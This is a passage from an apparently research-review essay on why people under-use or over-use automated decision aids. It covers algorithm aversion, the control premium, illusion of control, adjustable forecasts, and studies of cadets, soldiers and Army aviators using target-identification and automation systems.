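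*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* describes a related task in which participants had to find a hostile ship within a group of moving ships and identify whether it was "shadowing" their own ship by moving parallel to it or "hunting" it by gradually closing in. A single movement is weak evidence of a ship's intentions, because an innocent vessel might happen to turn the same way. Several movements in a row are stronger evidence, but watching for them delays the decision.

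People usually stop collecting evidence too early in such tasks and seldom use optional aids appropriately, so operators in the 2025 study had two habits to improve. Once they could choose freely, they collected less evidence and used the aid less often than the training had required, but they still performed better than on unaided trials.

The improvement is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the required use contributed. People who can turn on a helpful aid should do better than people without one, whatever their training. Operators may also have improved because they collected more evidence or had become more familiar with the ships. A study could isolate the effect of required use by comparing these operators with others who had the same amount of practice and the same free choice but had never had to use the aid. Because the training combined required use of the aid with collecting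 extra evidence, a study could also require the aid in one group and extra evidence in another.

The drop in use does not show that the old reluctance had returned. In the 2007 experiment, operators made a single choice with one option known to be better, so refusing the better machine was a mistake. In the ship task, they could decide repeatedly, and leaving the aid off might be sensible when the evidence was already clear. Patton and colleagues consider the required behaviour better than what people normally do, which suggests that operators gave up some of the benefit. Their results don't show whether operators thought the aid was no longer worth using or knew it was worth using but preferred to work without it.

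Required use probably acts on both beliefs and motives. It gives operators feedback on what happens when they rely on the aid, although they may still not learn how often they would have been right alone. It also gives them practice in relying on something other than themselves, which may come to feel normal even if it was uncomfortable at first. A good early experience could also raise operators' trust in the aid relative to their self-confidence, and higher relative trust was associated with greater use in Patton's earlier experiments.

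This approach carries a risk because operators who have to use an imperfect aid will also see its mistakes, and seeing a statistical model's mistakes put people off it in Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments. The ship operators, however, worked with the aid and could see the results of their combined effort. People may forgive an aid's errors more easily when they have succeeded with its help than when they have only compared its answers with the truth.

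The two forms of training also suit different jobs. Feedback and scenario training suit an operator who has to choose between two complete sources, such as their own reading of a batch of images and the machine's. They take little time, but somebody has to supply reliable scores. Required use suits work in which the operator turns an aid on and off throughout the day and the best choice changes with the situation. Patton and colleagues suggest short periods of required use for settings where operators want to remain free to decide.

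An experimenter could require one group to use the aid, give a second group feedback and scenario training, and give a third group all three, then offer everyone the same free choice. If people who had practised with the aid refused it less often than people who had received only feedback and scenario training, some of the refusals that remained in 2007 probably came from unfamiliarity with relying on a machine. If practice made no difference, a settled preference for one's own work or a lasting disbelief in the feedback scores would be more likely.

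## Competing with the machine and paying to keep control

In the 2007 experiment, 55 percent of operators refused the better machine even after seeing both error counts. Those who believed the counts must have had some other motive, which can't be identified from the disuse rates. They may have wanted to beat the machine, felt more in control when relying on themselves, thought they ought to earn their own reward, or liked having their own answers decide the result. The remedy depends on the motive. Someone who sees the machine as a rival might accept it if it were presented as a piece of equipment, but someone who wants to earn the reward would still object.

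### The machine as a rival

In a 2009 experiment, Beck and colleagues tested whether people are unwilling to use a machine because they are competing with it. They call this a John Henry effect, after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill, won, and died of the effort. They expected the effect to grow with operators' personal investment in working unaided, so the alternative to the machine was the operator's own performance for some and another person's for others.

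All the operators knew the error counts, but those whose own performance was at stake refused better machines more often (disuse) and accepted worse machines less often (misuse) than those who chose between another person and the machine. Paying less attention to the counts could explain the greater disuse, but it should also have increased misuse. Studying the counts more carefully could explain the lower misuse, but it should also have reduced disuse. The table gives the pattern that each explanation predicts for operators with their own performance at stake, relative to the other group.

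| Explanation | Disuse | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups dislike machines equally | Same | Same |
| Having their own score at stake makes operators careless about the counts | Higher | Higher |
| Having their own score at stake makes operators study the counts more carefully | Lower | Lower |
| Operators favour their own performance | Higher | Lower |

A general dislike of machines cannot explain the difference, because both groups could choose a machine. Everyday behaviour is also evidence against such a dislike. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that people widely rely on algorithms to search the web, correct their spelling and choose films.

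Operators in the experiment tended to favour their own performance. Rivalry with the machine may explain this, but a sense of duty could also produce the same pattern. Operators who rely on their own answers have earned whatever they receive, while those who choose between a stranger and a machine have not, whichever they pick. Some participants in the coupon experiments gave this kind of reason.

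Operators also know things about themselves that the counts don't show, and they lack this information about a stranger. Someone who was tired for the first 50 slides, or who learned late in the session where soldiers tend to hide, has some reason to expect fewer errors next time.

Doubts about the counts could have the same effect. People may question their own score when it is unflattering but readily accept a flattering one. This would again increase disuse (refusing a better machine) without increasing misuse (relying on a worse one). But these operators would be making appraisal errors, because they would still believe they were better than the machine.

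An experimenter could isolate rivalry by putting every participant's own performance at stake and changing only the description of the machine. One group might be told that the machine was an opponent whose score would appear beside theirs, and the other that it was standard equipment. More disuse and less misuse in the first group would be good evidence of a John Henry effect. Asking both groups whether they or the machine had made fewer errors would show whether the description had also changed their beliefs.

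### Illusion of control

Competition could make people overconfident. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, predicted that competition, choice, familiarity and involvement would have this effect in games of chance, because people associate these factors with skill. In one of her studies, people cut cards against either a confident or a nervous competitor, although the competitor's manner could not affect the cards.

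Langer defined the illusion of control as an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". By this definition, the illusion is a mistaken belief, and someone who refuses the detector because of it makes an appraisal error. Dzindolet and colleagues used the idea differently when they suggested that people rely on themselves in order to have the illusion. In their account, people want the feeling and could knowingly give up coupons to get it, which would be an action bias.

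The evidence for the illusion is weaker than its fame suggests. In Langer's best-known study, as Clark and Wohl (2021) describe it, office workers could buy a $1 lottery ticket, which was a card with a football player on it. Twenty-seven people chose their ticket and 26 received one that matched a chooser's. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had chosen were more reluctant to sell, apparently because they thought they were more likely to win. But the blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) points to a 1995 article by Kühberger and colleagues, who tried to replicate this and related findings in four experiments and failed each time.

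In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and found that choosing rarely made people feel more likely to succeed when the options were equally good. In one experiment, participants received 50 cents and could bet any part of it on a number from one to six. Those who chose their number and those who received one at random both bet 21 cents on average.

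Klusowski and colleagues also suggest other reasons for Langer's result. The office workers may have liked the player on their card, or feared they would regret selling a ticket that went on to win. Some people may also believe from the start that one option is luckier. If 30 percent of people think the middle of three tickets is the most likely to win, all of them will take it when they can choose, but only a third of them, or 10 percent of people, will get it by random assignment. The choosers will then be more confident on average, even though choosing did not raise anyone's confidence.

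These experiments were mostly lotteries, whereas the slide task depends on skill, so working through 200 slides could give participants a sense of control that picking a number does not. But they made the coupon decision after answering every slide, when they could no longer change how many they had got right. In two of the lottery experiments, some participants chose their numbers after the computer had drawn the winner but before it revealed the result. They felt no more likely to win than people who received numbers at random. An illusion of control is therefore a doubtful explanation for the coupon choices, although people may still want to feel in control.

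### How much people pay to bet on themselves

In *The Control Premium*, the economists Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) asked people to bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and compared these bets with people's stated beliefs. The control premium is what people give up, by their own estimate, to keep the result dependent on themselves.

A 2012 working paper by Owens and colleagues describes the method. Each participant prepared for a ten-question logic quiz and had a partner who would take a different one. Participants saw each question from both quizzes for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that whoever was taking that quiz would answer it correctly. They did not know that they would later choose between bets. Before taking the quiz, each made ten choices between $20 if they answered a particular question correctly and $20 if their partner answered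 another one correctly. The screen showed the two probabilities the participant had stated, but not the questions, so they could not revise their estimates.

If *p*ₛ is the participant's stated chance of being right and *p*ₘ the partner's, then choosing oneself as the worse bet costs

$20 × (*p*ₘ − *p*ₛ)

A participant who gives herself 50 percent and her partner 55 percent would therefore pay $1 to bet on herself.

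Each question was equally likely to come up on either side of the choice, so people with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would have bet on themselves half the time. Based on their own stated beliefs, participants should have bet on themselves in 56.3 percent of choices. In three versions of the experiment, they did so in 59.9 percent. Overconfidence accounts for about two thirds of the excess over 50 percent, and the control premium for the rest. In a fourth version, participants chose while looking at the questions and never stated any probabilities. They bet on themselves in 64.9 percent of choices, which would leave 58 percent of the excess unexplained by overconfidence. The rate may have been lower in the other three versions because participants saw both probabilities side by side and were embarrassed to pick the lower one. The published article compares the 64.9 percent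 rate with a predicted rate of 56.4 percent.

On average, participants gave up 8 to 15 percent of their expected earnings from the bets, or $0.62 to $1.19. The range reflects uncertainty about when each person would have switched to betting on her partner. Someone who bets on herself at even odds but on her partner when the partner is 20 points ahead switches somewhere in between. The higher average assumes that she switches halfway, and the lower one assumes that she paid nothing unless her choices show that she did. Under the second assumption, 45 of the 69 people whose choices fitted a fixed switching point paid nothing, 18 paid an average of about $3 to keep control, and six paid to avoid it.

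Participants also had little money at stake in each choice. Only a third were paid for this part of the experiment, and for only one of their ten choices, so each choice had a 1 in 30 chance of counting. Giving up $1 in one choice reduced a participant's expected pay by about three cents. People might pay less if every choice counted.

Owens and colleagues considered whether people avoided betting on their partner because they knew too little about that person. Some participants were told their partner's score on an earlier quiz, the partner's confidence about the question and how often other people had answered it correctly. The average premium per person did not shrink with this information, but the share of all choices attributable to a preference for control fell from 4.4 to 0.4 percentage points. A few participants who often bet on their partner against their own estimates accounted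 for much of that fall, so the results don't settle how much private knowledge matters.

### When stated beliefs also contain the wish for control

Measuring the control premium requires honest estimates of people's chances of success. To encourage accuracy, Owens and colleagues asked each person to state her chance of succeeding at the task, *p*, and then drew a random number, *x*, between 0 and 1. If *x* was no higher than *p*, she won the prize if she succeeded at the task. If *x* was higher, she entered a lottery that paid the prize with probability *x*. Stating her true belief gives her the best chance of the prize, but if she would rather win by her own performance, she can overstate it to make the lottery less likely.

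Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, give a model from which one can derive the size of this distortion. Let *π* be a person's true belief and let the prize be worth 1. Suppose that winning through her own performance is worth an extra *c*. If we leave aside any wish to look good, stating *p* gives her an expected value of

(1 + *c*)*πp* + (1 − *p*²)/2

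The first term is the value of winning by her own performance, and the second is her chance of winning the lottery. Setting the derivative to zero gives

*p* = (1 + *c*)*π*

She therefore overstates her belief by exactly the proportion that she values control. Benoît and colleagues estimated this proportion by comparing the usual method with one in which people bet on themselves whatever they stated, so overstating gained them no control. Under the usual method, people's stated beliefs were 18 percent higher than their true ones. At least 68 percent of what would normally count as overconfidence was deliberate overstatement.

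This suggests that *The Control Premium* attributes too much self-reliance to overconfidence and too little to the desire for control, as Owens and colleagues suspected. If a participant believes she has a 50 percent chance and her partner has 55 percent, but she states 59 percent for herself, betting on herself looks like a sound way to win money, although by her true beliefs it lowers her expected winnings by $1.

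The same problem affects any experiment that asks operators, just before they choose, which source is better. An operator who wants to rely on himself may report that he is better to justify that choice. Asking operators to recall the two error counts would leave less room for this than asking how well they expect to do.

An 18 percent preference for winning by one's own performance would explain some refusals in the soldier-detection experiments but not others. A person with this preference would choose their own answers if 1.18 times their accuracy exceeded the machine's. In the coupon example, the participant was right on 70 percent of slides and the detector on 85 percent. Since 1.18 × 70 is about 83, the participant would narrowly choose the detector. When the detector makes half as many errors as the participant, the participant would choose their own answers only if they had made fewer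 than 53 errors in 200. But the estimate comes from choices between oneself and a lottery, and people may feel differently about a machine.

Benoît and colleagues also found that people liked betting that they had done well on a quiz but disliked betting that they had done badly. Both bets depend on one's own performance, so a wish for control alone should have made both attractive, and pride fits the result better. Earlier work by Heath and Tversky, which they discuss, found that in subjects where people felt competent, they preferred bets on their own answers to equally good random bets. Telling an operator that he has made 60 errors might therefore weaken his wish to rely on himself as well as correct his belief about how well he performs. If so, some of the fall in disuse after feedback in the 2007 study came from a change in motive.

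### Is it an error to pay for control?

The participant in the coupon example gave up $0.75 by relying on their own performance, which may be a fair price for the satisfaction of earning their own lunch. Owens and colleagues make a similar point about welfare. Losing money because of a false belief clearly leaves a person worse off, but it isn't clear that giving up money to keep control does.

The data offer some support for treating the choice as a purchase. In the three main versions of the experiment, 69 of 84 participants made choices consistent with a fixed switching point, as buyers with a maximum price would. Participants almost always took a bet that they estimated to be more than 20 points better than the other. Choices driven by confusion or habit would probably have been less orderly.

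The 2007 experiment is evidence against the idea that operators deliberately gave up money to keep control. Scenario training reduced refusals from 55 to 29 percent without offering operators any more money. People who had weighed control against the reward and chosen control should not have changed their minds after following an ideal decision maker's reasoning. Either many operators had not thought about the cost, or they did what they thought the experimenter wanted.

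The experimenters' standard, which counts only success at the task, is easier to defend for a soldier than for a student choosing coupons, because the soldier's errors harm other people. With the accuracies in the coupon example, a gunner who relied on his own judgement would make 15 more errors in every 100 identifications than his device. He would keep the satisfaction of deciding, while the people he misidentified would bear the harm without having agreed to it. His preference for control can be rational for him and still be a bad basis for the decision.

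The price of self-reliance offers a way to test whether participants are really buying control. If each of the ten paid trials earns *R* for a correct answer, relying on oneself costs the participant in the example

10 × *R* × (0.85 − 0.70) = 1.5*R*

Keeping control costs $0.75 at $0.50 a trial, $7.50 at $5, and $75 at $50. An experimenter could announce both error counts, confirm that participants believed them, and raise the amount per trial, *R*, until they switched to the detector. Someone who switches at $7.50 has put a rough price on control. If many people refused to switch even at $75, it would be hard to keep calling their choice a small indulgence.

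Raising the reward is an imperfect test, because control may be worth more when the prize is larger. In Benoît and colleagues' model, control increases the value of a fixed prize by some proportion. If that proportion stayed the same as the prize grew, raising *R* would never change the participant's choice. Someone who secretly disbelieved the counts would not switch either. This is another possible reason why credit points had no significant effect in Cornelius's experiment. The experimenter should therefore also widen the gap in accuracy while holding the reward constant. A participant who values control at 18 percent of the prize and is right on 70 percent of slides would refuse a detector that was right on 80 percent but accept one that was right on 90 percent.

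Another version could pay the reward to a different student. Participants would still choose whether their own answers or the machine's counted, but they would lose nothing by choosing badly. They would no longer have a duty to earn their own reward, and concern for the other student should lead them to choose the better source. Those who still relied on themselves would be putting rivalry, pride or the wish to decide ahead of that student's interests. Their choice would resemble the gunner's much more closely than the original coupon decision did.

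### Letting people change the answer a little

If people refuse a machine because it leaves them no part in the result, a small part might be enough to persuade them to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* with a forecasting task. Participants predicted the percentile ranks of 20 high school students on a standardized mathematics test. They could use a statistical model's forecasts or their own, and accurate forecasts earned a bonus. They knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

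In the first study, 32 percent of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. Among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it, as did 73 percent of those who could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts entirely. Both groups that could make changes made more accurate forecasts and earned more than the group that could not, because more of their members used the model.

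The second study reduced the permitted adjustment.

| Permitted change to each forecast | Participants who chose the model |
|---|---:|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

Adjusting a forecast by up to 2 percentiles can remove at most 2 points from an average error of 17.5, yet participants found this option almost as attractive as adjusting by up to 10. People who mainly wanted to correct the model's mistakes should have cared about the limit. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that participants wanted some control over the forecast but not necessarily more of it. Most did not use the full adjustment they were allowed, and those limited to 2 percentiles changed the forecasts by 1.33 on average.

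*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that a desire for authorship of the result explains both the control premium and the appeal of adjustable forecasts. This desire would also explain why a token change is enough. It differs from rivalry, since an operator who adjusts a machine's answer is working with the machine. It also need not be specific to machines. In a further experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, letting people adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46 to 69 percent, and the share who chose another person's from 21 to 41 percent.

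However, the studies do not isolate an action bias. Participants knew the model's average error but had not seen their own, so many may have thought they were the better forecasters. People who believe this will naturally prefer a model they can correct, even slightly. To test whether letting people adjust the model also reduces intent errors, an experimenter would need to offer adjustment to people who had seen both their own error and the model's.

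Letting people adjust a model may also change their beliefs about it. In the third study, participants first made ten forecasts by an assigned method and then chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30 percent chose to use it unchanged in the second round, compared with 12 percent of those who had not. They also rated its accuracy higher relative to their own. A lack of feedback could explain part of this difference, because participants who had to accept the model's forecasts made none themselves and so did not learn how well they performed.

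People who could adjust the model's forecasts freely were no more satisfied than those who could adjust them within a limit, and their forecasts were less accurate. In the second round, people who could change forecasts by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, about the same as those who used the model unchanged (18.2). The average error was 20.3 for people who could change forecasts freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own judgment. People chose their own methods, so these differences may partly reflect who chose each one. But the groups offered the limited option also forecast better overall than those offered the unlimited one.

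The detector's answer is either "present" or "absent", so participants can't adjust it by 2 percentiles, but they could be allowed to overrule it on a few slides. Suppose the participant who made 60 errors can overrule the detector, which made 30, on 10 of the 200 slides. If every change is wrong, the combined total rises to 40 errors, which is still far fewer than the participant made alone. If the 10 slides are chosen at random from those on which the two disagree, about 7 changes will be wrong and 3 right, for a total of about 34. If the participant overrules the detector only on clear sightings, as in the earlier breakdown into easy and hard slides, all 10 changes could be right and the total would fall to 20.

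A gunner can already overrule an identification device every time it responds, so giving him only a little control would mean taking some away. He may resent this more than a student who never had that control. The kind of override also matters more than the number. A designer could let the gunner hold fire whatever the device indicated, but prevent him from firing at a target it had identified as a friend. He would still take part in every decision, and his overrides could not cause the friendly-fire deaths the device was meant to prevent.

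## Do trained soldiers behave like the students?

A gunner has more at stake than a student choosing coupons. He has also practised identifying targets, works under pressure, and may have used equipment that failed. These differences could make him more or less willing to rely on a machine. Researchers have tested automated aids with cadets, soldiers, drone operators and Army pilots. The best of this evidence suggests that soldiers, like students, adjust too little to an aid's advice. But none of these studies showed soldiers both error counts and then asked whose answers should decide a reward, so they provide much less evidence about intent errors.

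### Gulf War stories and a prediction about combat

Dzindolet and colleagues predicted in 2001 that disuse might be a bigger problem than misuse in combat, where mistakes can be lethal. They cited the Gulf War interviews about switched-off systems as support, but these are anecdotes with no details of the systems or the soldiers' reasons. The soldiers can't have meant BCIS or CIDDS, because the Army developed both after the war.

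Turning a system off is not always disuse, because a soldier could have a very good reason to do it. During the same war, US forces used lights and heat-reflecting tape to help their own side recognise them. According to *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, these markings also made it very easy for the enemy to identify targets.

In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The case shows how much harm disuse can do, but not how common it is. People remember it because it ended in disaster, whereas a crew that rightly overrules its equipment attracts little attention.

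The prediction also depends on which feature of combat has the strongest effect. Dzindolet and colleagues expected high stakes to make people rely on themselves, but fatigue and competing tasks to make them rely on automation. Soldiers in combat face all of these at once. The researchers called for tests in more combat-like conditions.

### West Point cadets identify aircraft

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had taken part in the same experiment in 2022. The civilians were no older than 25 and had attended university.

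Participants had to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised on five pictures with feedback, then judged ten more with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. After most of their first answers, they received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested. As in the coupon experiments, the advice came after participants had answered, but here they could still act on it.

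The main analysis covers the five easier pictures, where participants could check the advice against a guide. Cadets changed their answers to match wrong AI advice on 3.9 percent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, compared with 9.0 percent for civilians. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

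Kahn and colleagues had also expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion, which they defined as rejecting correct AI advice. The rates were almost identical, at 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians. At face value, cadets are less prone to over-reliance than civilians but just as prone to under-use, and under-use is by far the more common fault in both groups.

### What the aversion rate counts

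The aversion rate probably includes many trials on which participants agreed with the AI from the start, because Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only when a participant switched to match it. Under that rule, a cadet who correctly answered "enemy" and kept that answer after the AI gave the same one would count as having rejected correct advice.

Each participant judged five easy pictures, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there should be about 524 AI-advised trials for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians. The analysis has 516 and 1,592, so it seems to include nearly all AI-advised trials, whether or not the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. The table gives estimates of how often participants could have rejected correct advice, assuming their first answers were as accurate as their practice answers.

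| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trials in the analysis | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials with correct advice (about half) | 258 | 796 |
| Accuracy in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Expected disagreements with correct advice | 59 | 382 |
| Trials counted as algorithm aversion | 229 | 718 |

Cadets could have disagreed with correct advice and rejected it at most about 59 times, so most of the 229 trials counted as aversion must be trials in which they agreed with the advice. Under this rule, someone who never changed an answer would score about 50 percent for aversion and zero for automation bias, whatever they thought of AI. Two groups that seldom change their answers will therefore have similar aversion rates, so the figures cannot show that cadets and civilians are equally averse to AI.

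Even a real refusal to follow the AI's advice would not have been disuse. The experimenters randomised whether the advice was right, so it was about as accurate as a coin toss, and participants lost nothing on average by ignoring it. They didn't know this, and those who heard that the AI had been extensively tested had some reason to expect better.

### Training, selection or skill

The finding on over-reliance is more secure, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may have taught cadets to question advice, though they leave the cause open. Cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians scored 52 percent in practice, which is close to guessing when there are two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice that might be good. The civilians may have relied on the AI more because they needed more help, or because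 some of them weren't paying attention.

Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but a score based on five pictures is a poor measure of skill. If all the pictures were equally hard, luck alone would produce about three quarters of the variation in the civilians' scores and three fifths of the variation in the cadets'. The adjustment therefore removes only part of any difference in skill.

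Selection could matter too. West Point chooses its cadets, and 236 of the 529 whom the course director invited completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit. The three years between the surveys also gave the cadets more time to get used to AI. They scored higher than the civilians on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, but this index did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is some evidence against AI education as the explanation. Testing the same cadets when they arrive and again before they graduate would better measure the effect of training, especially if students at a civilian university were tested alongside them.

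The experiment cannot separate appraisal errors from intent errors, because nobody told participants how accurate the AI was or asked them, just before the final answer, whether they or the AI was more likely to be right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The attitude survey suggests that appraisal played some part, since people who doubt that AI is more accurate than humans have a reason to keep their own answers, and this doubt was more common among cadets than civilians. Civilians who thought AI more accurate outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points.

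Cadets seemed to treat advice from a machine much like advice from a person. They changed their answers about as often after advice from the AI (6.5 percent of trials) as after advice from the human analyst (6.1 percent). The description of the adviser mattered more. Cadets changed their answers on 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and on 4.6 percent when it was described as still undergoing testing. Students in the coupon experiments, by contrast, rejected the detector more often than a human aid. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the students had watched their aid through 200 slides and then made one choice about all its answers.

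### Australian cadets ignore the labels

Trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy responded even less to AI in a shooting task. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainees to protect a patrol with a remote-controlled gun. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and could click a mouse to shoot the person who appeared. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of an object-recognition system, and these labels could be right or wrong.

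The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the correct decision, although their accuracy left plenty of room for improvement. In one set of clips, the person carried either a rifle or a camera. If the estimates for the sharper footage are read as coming from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that trainees decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the person had a rifle but only 29 percent of the time when the person had a camera, which means they shot most of the people with cameras.

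The study could still have missed a moderate effect. Given the margin of error, correct labels could have changed that 29 percent to anything between about 21 and 39 percent. Dobos and colleagues suggest that trainees relied on their own eyes, partly because the instructions had warned that labels might be inaccurate. They point out that those who debate military AI tend to assume that people will pay attention to it.

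This is not clear evidence of disuse, because across all the scenarios the labels were wrong as often as they were right. Cadets do well to disregard a label that is equally likely to be right or wrong about whether an object is a rifle or a camera. To find out whether cadets under-use good advice, experimenters would have to give them an aid that is usually right.

### Soldiers with useful aids

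Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, had 28 soldiers look for human targets in an immersive virtual environment and identify them as friendly or hostile, with and without a system that highlighted targets. The system helped the soldiers find more targets, especially at night.

In some conditions, the system detected one side better than the other, so a highlight also gave a clue to the target's identity. Suppose it highlights 90 of 100 hostile figures and 60 of 100 friendly ones. Then 90 of the 150 highlighted figures, or 60 percent, are hostile, and a soldier should be somewhat more willing to call a highlighted figure hostile. The soldiers moved their threshold in the right direction but not far enough, an effect called "sluggish beta."

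Soldiers and students match most closely here, because participants in the dot experiments also moved too little towards the advice. Military experience evidently did not remove the problem, but as with the students, the cause is not necessarily distrust of the machine.

Telling people how an aid behaves seems to help. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Hollands reports that participants who knew which side the system favoured were more likely to identify targets accordingly. Part of the problem was therefore appraisal, since people can't make full use of an aid's signal without knowing how much weight to give it.

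Combat identification devices raise the same problem with the answer "unknown". Suppose that half of all targets are friendly, that a device never mistakes an enemy for a friend, and that a share *f* of friendly soldiers have equipment that does not reply. Every enemy then produces "unknown", as do the friends whose equipment fails, so the chance that an "unknown" target is hostile is

1/(1 + *f*)

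If half of the friendly equipment fails, the chance is 67 percent, and the ideal shift in threshold for a shooter with a *d′* of 2 is 0.35. If a quarter fails, the chance is 80 percent, and the ideal shift for the same shooter is 0.69. The display shows the same word in both cases, so a shooter who does not know the failure rate cannot tell how far to shift.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) examined this in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*. Their 24 participants used a simulated rifle-mounted device at different levels of reliability, and half knew the level. The researchers measured reliance by how much the device changed participants' readiness to call a target hostile. Those who knew the reliability adjusted their reliance more appropriately, which fits the earlier finding that performance feedback reduces disuse.

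Soldiers may also need an aid more when they can see less. In the live-fire experiment, military police wore goggles that let through about 75, 10 or 2 percent of light. Each scenario had ten threat targets and five friendly ones. The identification system's effect on friendly fire depended significantly on how dark the goggles were. Results from clear daylight may therefore be a poor guide to how soldiers use the same device at dusk.

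### Army pilots with four tasks at once

Most of these experiments gave participants one task, but *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) had 17 Army aviators monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources in a simulator. The aviators had flown an average of almost 2,200 hours. They could turn on automation for any task themselves or accept a prompt to do so when their performance dropped. Each completed four trials of about five minutes, two with 70 percent reliable automation and two with 90 percent reliable automation.

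Task scores rose by an average of 1.06 points for every additional 10 percent of the time the automation was on. This suggests that some aviators could have scored higher by using it more, but they chose when to use it, so the relationship may partly reflect differences between trials or people. The automation did not make the work feel easier. Ranes and colleagues think the aviators continued to monitor it.

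The aviators used the automation about as much when it was 70 percent reliable as when it was 90 percent reliable. Dzindolet and colleagues had found the same lack of response to reliability among students whose detector answered first. The aviators may not have noticed the difference. A person would need to see roughly 30 outcomes at each level to tell 70 from 90 percent with reasonable confidence, which is a lot to track while doing four jobs. Ranes and colleagues suggest instead that both levels seemed good enough.

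Trust questionnaires did not predict use either, whether they asked about automation in general or about the system the aviators had just used. But with only 17 people, a correlation between general trust and use would have to reach about .48 to be statistically significant. Wiczorek and Meyer found a weaker link than that among students, and a link that weak would usually not reach significance in a study this small.

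The kind of task and how busy the aviators were did matter. They turned on the automation themselves in 59 of 68 trials for resource management and 51 of 68 for tracking, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a higher workload. These results are hard to explain by a general preference for doing everything oneself, and they support the idea that the pressures of combat may lead soldiers to use automation more as well as less.

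Ranes and colleagues emphasise the value of control, because automation that aviators turned on unprompted accounted for more of the total use than automation they turned on after a prompt. Timing may be a simpler explanation, since an aviator can turn automation on at the start of a trial, but a prompt appears only after performance has dropped, when less time remains.

*Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, by Wilson, Long and colleagues, reports an earlier Army experiment that also compared 70 and 90 percent reliability, with 22 drone operators. Each operator used one version of a system that reported possible enemy vehicles during an hour-long simulated mission. Scores on two standard trust questionnaires did not differ between the groups. On a single question, operators with the better system were more inclined to believe it over themselves when uncertain. The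 researchers recorded how often operators acted on the system's reports but did not publish a comparison between the groups, so the experiment provides evidence about trust but not about disuse.

Wilson and colleagues also mention that Army drone operators reject a highly reliable automatic landing feature and land by hand, which involves a long checklist and more risk of human error. If this is common, it is a better example of disuse than the Gulf War stories, because we know what the operators do instead and it appears to be worse. But Wilson and colleagues give no figures, and operators might land by hand to stay in practice in case the feature fails.

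### The choice that soldiers have not faced

An experimenter could test whether soldiers make intent errors as often as students by repeating the 2007 procedure with both groups, giving everyone feedback and asking them to state, before they chose, which error count was lower. If 55 percent of students and 35 percent of soldiers refused the better machine, about 93 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The West Point study had enough cadets for this, but the studies of aviators and drone operators were far too small.

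The reward should also resemble what a soldier has at stake. The military studies gave people course credit and a $100 gift card for taking part, regardless of whether their answers were right. An experimenter could let the chosen answers determine the score of the soldier's whole unit in a training exercise, so that someone who insisted on their own answers would be letting down their comrades.

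Half of the soldiers could decide whether to rely on the machine at leisure, and half while handling other tasks. Within each group, the stakes could be high for some soldiers and low for others. If high stakes increased refusals even among busy soldiers, that would be the first direct support for the 2001 prediction. If busy soldiers accepted the machine whatever the stakes, the greater danger in combat might be that they would also accept an unreliable one.
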